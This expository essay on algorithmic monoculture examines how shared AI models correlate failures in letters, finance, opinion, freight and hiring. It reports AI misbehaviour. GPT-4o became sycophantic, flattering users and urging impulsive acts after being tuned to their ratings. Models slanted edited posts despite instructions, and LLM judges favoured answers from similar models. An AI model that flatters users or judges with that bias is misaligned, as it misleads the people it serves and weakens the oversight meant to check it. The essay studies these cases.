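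To find the expected square, let N be the number of neglectful institutions out of n, p the probability that any one of them is neglectful, and ρ the correlation between any two. Multiplying N by itself pairs each institution once with itself and once with each of the others. Pairing an institution with itself adds 1 with probability p. Pairing it with another adds 1 only if both are neglectful, which by the definition of correlation has probability p² + ρp(1 − p). There are n(n − 1) such pairings, so

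E[N²] = np + n(n − 1)[p² + ρp(1 − p)]

Subtracting the square of the average, (np)², leaves the variance:

Var(N) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 institutions and p at 0.1, the variance is 9 if the institutions are independent, 98.1 if the correlation between them is 0.1, and 900 if they share one model. Adding 100, the square of the average, gives an expected harm of 109, 198 and 1,000 respectively. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the harm because it applies to 9,900 pairings.

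Harm can also depend on the number of neglectful institutions in other ways, and in one of them sharing is safer.

| How harm arises | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each institution adds the same harm | Expected harm 10 | Expected harm 10 |
| Harm grows with the square of the number | Expected harm 109 | Expected harm 1,000 |
| Harm begins above 30 institutions | Chance of about 6 in a billion | Chance of 10% |
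| One institution does all the damage | Chance of 99.997% | Chance of 10% |

With independent models, harm is almost impossible if it takes more than 30 neglectful institutions to cause it. If one is enough, harm is almost certain, because at least one of 100 institutions will nearly always fail when each has a separate 10% chance of doing so.

The average correlation isn't enough to calculate the risk of passing a threshold. Suppose 32 of the institutions share a model and the other 68 each have their own. The average correlation across all pairs is about 0.1, but the chance that more than 30 institutions are neglectful is 10%, the same as if all 100 shared one model. Now suppose all 100 have separate models, but there is a 10% chance that every developer trains on the same dataset, which makes the models behave identically. The correlation is again 0.1, but the chance of passing the threshold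 is only 1%. Researchers who measure how alike models are would therefore also need to know how many institutions depend on the most popular one.

These comparisons keep p at 0.1. If p rises to 1 because nobody rewards the attribute, as the incentive view suggests it might, all 100 institutions neglect it however many models they use, and sharing a model makes no difference. At a p of 0.9, harm that grows with the square of the number of institutions neglecting the attribute is 8,109 with independent models and 9,000 with a shared one. That is an increase of 11%, whereas at a p of 0.1 the shared model does about nine times as much harm. Sharing a model therefore increases harm most, proportionally, for attributes that most institutions would otherwise have got right.

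A shared model could also have a lower p than the models it replaces, perhaps because its developer has more money to spend on it. If harm is additive, any reduction in p is a gain. If harm grows with the square, the shared model's p would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.011 just to match the harm from 100 independent models.

### Which attributes do which kind of harm

The harm from a missing appeal route comes closest to just adding up, because leaving it out of the hospital's letter doesn't make leaving it out of the bank's any worse. Whether omissions coincide matters only where someone else might have provided what was missing.

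The harm from inaccessible websites is closer to having a threshold. A blind shopper who can't use one supermarket's website can order from another, so the first few inaccessible sites are a nuisance, but the last few make it impossible to shop online. Similarly, a borrower whom one bank misjudges can apply to another. Public services often have no such threshold, because a resident has only one council to deal with.

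When the neglected attribute is variety, most of the harm comes from the correlation, because readers lose much less when ten publishers each overuse a different plot than when all ten overuse the same one.

Neglected security can do several kinds of harm. If 100 clinics hold copies of the same patient records, a thief needs only one insecure copy, so a shared model is safer on the figures above. If each clinic holds different patients' records, the harm grows with each clinic robbed. If the clinics can treat one another's patients during an attack, the worst harm begins only when too many are out of action at once. However, p may rise above 0.1 once the clinics share a model, because a flaw that opens 100 clinics is worth much more effort to an attacker than a flaw that opens one.

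### Fire sales and the stability of markets

Fire sales in finance are an example of harm that grows with the square of the number of firms selling. Many firms have to sell the same asset at once, and each sale lowers the price for the others. Suppose 100 firms each hold £1 million of a bond, and each firm that sells lowers the price by 0.1%. If 10 firms sell, the price falls by 1% and they lose £100,000 in total. If all 100 sell, the price falls by 10% and they lose £10 million. Some of that money goes to whoever buys the bonds cheaply, so it isn't all a loss to society, but a disorderly bond market can also make it harder for businesses and governments to borrow.

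The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains how AI could make such episodes more likely. Trading firms might take increasingly similar positions because they use the same few models or datasets, or because their own models converge on similar designs. If a shock then forced heavily indebted firms to sell, they would all be selling the same assets. According to the Bank, part of the problem is that a firm may not consider how its trades affect the market when others make the same trades. Market stability is then an unrewarded attribute, because each firm can wait for the others to protect it.

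A common flaw could harm lending even without a fire sale. If many banks built their credit models from the same open-source components, an error in those components could lead them all to underestimate the same risk and lend too much to the same kind of borrower. When the loans went bad, several large banks would take losses together and might all cut back on lending. The Bank of England compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which collective mispricing of risk helped cause. That crisis also shows that banks can make the same mistake without sharing an AI model.

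Similar strategies cause trouble even where nobody has blamed AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When some of them cut their positions, they contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, but the effect on other markets, including British government bonds, was limited. A correlated retreat can therefore do noticeable damage in one market without causing a general crisis.

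AI agents have so far had little opportunity to cause a fire sale. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee added that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each worked as its owner intended.

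Central banks are trying to find out how such agents would behave. *Project Logos* (2026) announces a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside simpler, rule-based managers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which conditions strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. The announcement includes no results. Breeden suggests that this work could also test whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. That would mean rewarding an agent for market stability instead of relying on its owner to care about it.

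Earlier simulations give some reason to doubt that language models would all rush to do the same thing. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared them with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Variety may protect a market from a run, although unpredictable investors cause other problems.

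### A small slant in many people's posts

When models edit what people write to one another, a slight bias can affect more than the posts they edit. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while keeping each writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the original and edited posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

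The models tended to slant the posts in a particular direction. One of Google's models, Gemma 3 12B, made posts more favourable on every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different families had largely similar slants. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this may be because the models learned from overlapping internet text. A few combinations of model and topic showed no clear slant. All the scores came from classifiers, so they don't measure how strongly a human reader would notice the change.

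The slant is partly an error, because the models were instructed to preserve the meaning. But a writer who likes the polished version may not notice a small shift in opinion, and readers never see the original. Developers therefore have little to gain from removing the last of the slant, as long as the post still supports the writer's side.

Tsirtsis and colleagues model what happens when people read these posts, change their minds a little and write again. In each round, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the posts they read:

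new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts

Here λ is how stubborn the person is. Before anyone reads a post, the AI moves it towards ν, the one opinion that the AI would leave unchanged:

opinion in the post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, ν is 0.8, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. The AI's first edit puts their posts at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. Reading these posts moves everyone's opinion to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They write their next posts from that opinion, and the AI again moves the posts towards 0.8. After this second round, everyone's opinion is about 0.541.

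The process settles when another round makes no difference. If x is the final opinion,

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

which gives x = 0.164 / 0.28, or about 0.586. Opinion has moved by 0.086, nearly three times as far as one edit moved it. Without the AI, everyone would have stayed at 0.5.

For people who are equally stubborn and, taken together, equally influential, the final shift is the shift from one edit multiplied by

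(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. The network can also reduce the slant. If λ is 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.91, and opinion ends up moving by 0.027, which is less than a single edit moves a post.

In the same model, variety helps most when the AIs slant in opposite directions. Suppose half the posts in everyone's feed pass through an AI with a ν of 0.8 and half through an AI with a ν of 0.2. The two slants cancel, and opinion stays at 0.5. If the second AI's ν is 0.7, the slants reinforce each other and opinion moves by about 0.071, which is most of the effect of using the first AI alone. Buying from two vendors does little good if their models lean the same way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models often do.

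Even opposed slants cancel only if people read both kinds of post. If the users of the two AIs with ν at 0.8 and 0.2 formed separate networks, one group would settle at about 0.586 and the other at about 0.414. The population average would still be 0.5, but people who started with the same opinion would end up disagreeing.

A platform can also change the direction of a slant through its instructions to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts, with 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate. The explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, but the clear bias disappeared when the researchers removed one instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. Gemma's edits had moved posts on abortion the other way. The two slants wouldn't necessarily offset each other, because the tasks were different. They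 do show that deployments needn't all lean in the direction most common among the models.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the model on a more realistic network by simulating opinions among about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections. They estimated the slant from Gemma's actual edits and gave users different starting opinions and degrees of stubbornness. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion ultimately shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of edits.

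The slant in the edits was measured, but its spread through the network was simulated, and nobody has observed opinion on a real platform moving this way. The simulated adopters accept every edit, whereas real users can reject one, and news or arguments from elsewhere could easily outweigh a shift of a few hundredths. In 2026 LinkedIn withdrew a feature that improved users' posts, after offering it for more than two years, so researchers could have compared users with and without access to such a feature.

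### A freight market that broke up a consensus

The opinion model has no penalty for holding a popular view. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which popular choices become more expensive. Each day for 30 days, 50 AI shippers ranked their three preferred carriers from a pool of 20. On the first day, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite when they faced the same set of carriers, but this consensus later largely broke up.

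With OpenAI's model and full lists of carriers, the three most popular carriers drew an average of 79% of first choices on day one. They couldn't carry all that freight, so many loads went to the shippers' second or third choices. Carriers that turned loads away also raised their prices, which encouraged shippers to try cheaper newcomers with no reviews. By the last few days, the top three carriers' share had dropped to 42% on a measure that gives recent choices more weight, compared with the 18% that random choices would have given.

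Capacity limits were the main reason loads spread to other carriers. When the researchers slowed price responses to a half or a fifth of the normal speed, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended the month with a similar share. The newcomers still got plenty of loads because the established carriers ran out of room.

The shippers paid for this correction, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and distance and their gain from trading halved. So even a consensus that fades within weeks can be expensive while people find out that everyone else has made the same choice.

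Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models didn't clearly help. The top three carriers' final share averaged 41%, compared with 46% in a larger set of runs with OpenAI's model alone, a difference that could have been chance. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better, cutting the share to 29% and doubling the shippers' gain from trading, mostly because fewer loads went undelivered. The shippers' extra gain didn't come from the carriers, since the combined gain of both groups rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

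All 50 shippers had prompts with the same wording apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability, so they may have agreed more at first than real companies would. The simulation also can't show whether a market would correct neglect of reliability. The market corrected crowding because it cost shippers money, but they lost nothing by ignoring reliability. A carrier's reliability affected its reviews, but not whether a load arrived or what the shipper paid.

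Prices can also make a consensus more dangerous. When too many shippers choose one freight carrier, its price rises and some go elsewhere. But in a fire sale, falling prices can force firms that bought with borrowed money to sell too, which lowers prices further. The Bank of England notes that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has consulted on publishing more about firms' combined positions in markets. Like the display of spare capacity, this might discourage firms from joining a crowded trade before a crisis. Once selling had begun, though, it might encourage them to sell before others do.

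## Whether shared neglect is noticed and repaired sooner

Crowding cost the freight shippers money, but institutions lose nothing when their letters omit the appeal route, so the omission lasts until somebody notices it and gets the developer to act. A defender of a shared model can argue that this happens sooner because everyone sees the same fault and one repair reaches every reader. A critic can reply that people usually spot faults by comparison, so a reader who has seen only one kind of letter won't know anything is missing.

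Suppose 100 institutions each send 1,000 refusal letters a month, and one in 20,000 letters that omit the appeal route draws a complaint that leads to a repair. If the institutions share a model that omits the route, the first such complaint comes after about 20,000 letters, or six days. An institution with its own model takes 20 months to send that many.

If the models are separate and each has a 10% chance of neglect, about ten institutions omit the route. Each sends about 20,000 deficient letters before its repair, for a total of about 200,000. A shared model has a 10% chance of neglect that leads to 20,000 deficient letters in total, so the expected number is 2,000. Sharing therefore cuts the expected number by a factor of 100, which is the number of institutions.

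The critic argues that fewer than one in 20,000 readers may complain when the model is shared, because they have no better letter to compare theirs with. With separate models, most letters explain how to appeal, and a patient who has received such a letter from the bank may ask why the hospital's doesn't. If losing that comparison makes readers 100 times less likely to complain, sharing no longer has an advantage, and if it stops them complaining altogether, the omission is permanent. But if every separate model omits the appeal route, readers have no comparison under polyculture either, and 100 developers each have to make the repair.

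### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A real case supports both arguments. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail.

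OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the two-task model, in which effort on one quality falls because another is now rewarded more.

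Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release checks measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

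The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI could undo the fault for them within days because it controlled the single model responsible, whereas the seed companies of 1970 couldn't recall a crop that was already planted.

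The speed depended on two circumstances that the letters lack, though. Users had talked to the previous version a few days earlier, so they could compare the two even though everyone now had the same one. Readers have no better version to remember if the model has never explained appeals. The people who disliked the flattery were also OpenAI's own users, whereas a patient who can't find the appeals office complains, if at all, to a hospital that doesn't mind the omission.

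Restoring the old version also removed only the increase in sycophancy, leaving any that was there before. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. A sudden decline is therefore much easier to catch than a quality that was always poor.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when users' ratings are good. Such a rule delays some releases and blocks some popular updates. It gives developers a reason to protect an attribute that customers don't reward, but only if somebody at the company has thought of it.

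### When the inspector is another model

Nobody can read every letter that a shared model writes, so institutions may ask a second model to check the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such a judge is impartial. Nine models judged the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 exam questions, marking each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions and used the results to measure how alike each judge and each model were:

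κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated as in the simplest null model, except that two wrong models agree only if they pick the same wrong option. Two models that each get 60% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 41% of the questions. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is about 0.49.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right 51% of the time on the multiple-choice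 questions and the smaller Qwen 41%.

This is probably because a judge accepts another model's wrong answer when it would have given the same answer itself. Goel and colleagues didn't establish this, because they had no way to make a judge less similar without also making it less capable. Their formula for chance agreement also doesn't adjust for differences in question difficulty.

Differences between models also help when one teaches another. Goel and colleagues had small models label the training data for larger ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar before training. A developer who uses a near-copy of a model to correct it should therefore expect less improvement.

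A written checklist might make a judge rely less on its own habits. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave five judges the same criteria and compared 5,003 verdicts from each with human ratings. Three were cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are classifiers that only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so one might expect them to make different mistakes from the language models.

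Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors, all on criteria with graded levels, and looked at the language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors. Combining the judges into a jury never significantly improved on the best single judge.

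Some of these errors are debatable. Among cases rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch also can't tell whether the judges had learned from the same material, although the Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data.

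The five judges did better on chemistry answers, matching the human verdict 76 to 81% of the time. That task is close to checking letters, since each criterion is whether a particular point is present. A judge told to look for the appeal route would probably find many of the letters that lack one. But the checklist may not mention appeals, because a model that leaves them out of its letters may also leave them out when it drafts the criteria.

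### Buying from several vendors

An institution that adds a second vendor pays for another contract and another round of testing, but it gets some protection against flaws in a shared component. In the simulated job market, fewer applicants had no prospect of work when firms used different models instead of the same one. A second vendor also helps if the first one's service fails. In their hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long outage at HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software, could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

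Having several vendors does little to counter an incentive they all share, as the unsafe log entries from rival companies' models suggest. Repairs also take longer when each developer has to make its own. The best argument for a second vendor is that it gives auditors something to compare again. If even one vendor's letters explain how to appeal, an auditor can show them to the other vendors' customers.

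### Drawing lots

When places are scarce, decision-makers can use the same model but partly randomize its results. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires giving people chances in proportion to their claims. If two patients have nearly equal claims to one kidney, the slightly weaker claim still counts.

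A full lottery would sometimes pass over an outstanding candidate for a hopeless one, so Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery around the cutoff. For example, three employers might use the same model to each choose two of three applicants to interview. The model estimates the applicants' chances of success at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Without a lottery, all three employers reject the third applicant. With a partial lottery, each employer interviews the first applicant and separately draws lots between the other two, with odds of 6 to 5 in favor of the second. The third applicant's chance of being rejected by all three falls from 100% to about 16%, while the second's rises from zero to about 9%. The average chance of success among those interviewed falls from 0.75 to about 0.73.

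In Jain and colleagues' simulations, each decision-maker had places for a quarter of the applicants and assigned half of them by a lottery around the cutoff. With more than two decision-makers, this reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by over 20%, and the expected quality of the choices fell by about 2%. One person could win several places in the simulations, so the share rejected by everyone may fall less in a market with a fixed number of jobs.

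A lottery can reduce accuracy even less if it is limited to people about whom the model is uncertain. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate offering job-search help to the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for a year. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the training data. People whom every version placed in the top quarter got help, and those whom only some versions placed there entered a lottery. For one type of model, the lottery assigned 32% of the places, yet the share of recipients who did stay unemployed for a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

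Lotteries address the shared component only where places are scarce. Jain and colleagues wouldn't use them in criminal trials, because each defendant deserves a verdict on the facts. Appeal notices aren't scarce, so there is no reason to allocate them by lottery. Lotteries also have an incentive problem, because the employer bears the small loss in quality while the benefit goes to applicants it may never meet.

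### Training models to fail independently

A developer could instead try to supply several models that don't all fail the same person. Cohen and colleagues study how far this is possible with a single dataset. Training usually involves randomness controlled by a number called a seed. Retraining with a new seed can correct only the mistakes that come from this randomness.

Their main positive result concerns learning methods that are stable in a particular sense. With the same seed but different training samples, the method makes the same prediction about a given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. This sounds like the opposite of variety, but it means that mistakes depend mostly on the seed, so new seeds give the person new chances. If one run errs on the person with probability q, below one half, and the developer trains k models on the same data, then

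chance that all k models err ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for all but a share √ρ of possible samples. With q at 0.1, ρ at 0.01 and three models, the bound is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Three models trained on separate data would all err 0.1% of the time.

The stable method needs a lot of data, because the amount grows at least roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 here. Collecting three separate samples takes only three times the data of one, so Cohen and colleagues recommend doing this unless a developer needs stability for other reasons. If the developer can't get more data, splitting what it has between two models may still make joint failure rarer than one model's errors, though each model alone will be less accurate.

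Cohen and colleagues warn that when mistakes come from gaps in the data, running several models gives "false security" unless independent data support them. All of this evidence is mathematical. It concerns shared components and yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, and it assumes that someone has already defined what counts as a mistake. Three independent collections of old letters could all lack appeal routes, and models trained on them would reproduce the gap with no error by the developer's standard.

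### Rewarding the attribute in training

The most direct remedy for a missing reward is to add one, and variety provides a good test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained models with a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each request, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and the model's reward is

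reward = quality × diversity

If the model writes four answers and two of them are the same joke, each of those two differs from two of the other three answers, so a quality of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A joke that differs from all three others and has a quality of 0.7 earns the full 0.7. Multiplying the two scores also keeps the reward low for answers that are varied but bad.

The table shows two of Meta's models before further training, after ordinary training for quality alone, and after DARLING. Each cell gives the average number of different answers on a test of variety, followed by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers in a standard comparison.

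| Model | Before | Quality only | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28; 31.9% | 2.08; 48.7% | 5.49; 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95; 44.6% | 2.31; 73.3% | 4.26; 80.4% |

Training for quality alone reduced variety in both models, as the incentive view predicts. Rewarding variety as well raised it above its original level and also improved quality. Li and colleagues suggest that trying more kinds of answer in training helps a model find better ones. When they asked the larger model four times for a shop that sells leather wallets, it named Amazon every time before DARLING and three different brands afterwards. If millions of people ask such a question, the change matters a good deal to the shops.

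AI judges measured the quality, so those results call for some caution, but DARLING also improved results on competition mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The extra requirement is mainly the classifier, which Li and colleagues trained on human judgements about which answers were equivalent.

A developer could similarly multiply the reward for a quick, accurate letter by a score for its appeal information. The score would have to check the office and deadline against the institution's real rules, or the model could score well with a convincing paragraph that sends people to the wrong place. This would change the training incentive, and a shared model would carry the improvement to every customer. But the developer still needs a reason to build the score and keep it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal was also a new reward, and it weakened the protection an older reward had provided.

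### What officials monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already lists "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" among the 12 risks in its guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The guide describes algorithmic monoculture as a risk that extends beyond any one organisation, because many users of the same model in areas such as employment and lending can fail together. It also warns that foundation models can become single points of failure for the systems built on them.

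The 2024 guide is voluntary, so it alone gives a hospital or a developer little reason to change. Its definition of monoculture also concerns correlated failures, and a letter that does everything its buyer asked might not count as a failure. NIST is now revising the guide's parent document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), because the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Homogenization isn't on that list, but the guide covers it under the same heading as bias, so its place in future guidance is uncertain.

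Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to go further and monitor how common monoculture is in hiring and how many people it shuts out. They explain that American employers report the make-up of their workforce in totals, which can't show whether ten companies rejected the same person. Discrimination law lets agencies investigate differences by race, sex or age, but the people every model rejects may have none of these in common. Market concentration isn't a reliable measure of monoculture either, because one vendor's models can disagree and rival vendors' models can reject the same people.

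They suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which follow the same applicants across many employers. Where privacy prevents linking those records, agencies could check employment surveys for longer job searches. Legislators could also require vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union does for very large online platforms. Such data can reveal disparities that a vendor's combined figures hide, as the pymetrics records did. Those records don't show that monitoring would lead anyone to fix the disparities, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may make other vendors less willing to share data.

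New York City's experience suggests that a weak duty achieves little. Its 2021 law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them, and researchers have found its effect limited. The official example of an audit also appears to merge data from many employers, which would hide the same kind of disparity.

Monitoring the letters could take little time. Reading ten letters from each of 100 institutions, at five minutes a letter, would take a regulator about 83 hours. The regulator should also ask which model wrote them. If the institutions whose letters lack the appeal route all use one model, while others' letters include it, the regulator could start with that model's developer. If the route is missing regardless of the model, the regulator would have to give institutions a reason to include it, such as a rule that a refusal without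 an appeal notice is invalid. The institutions would then bear the cost of keeping offices and deadlines up to date, and they could pass that demand on to their software suppliers.
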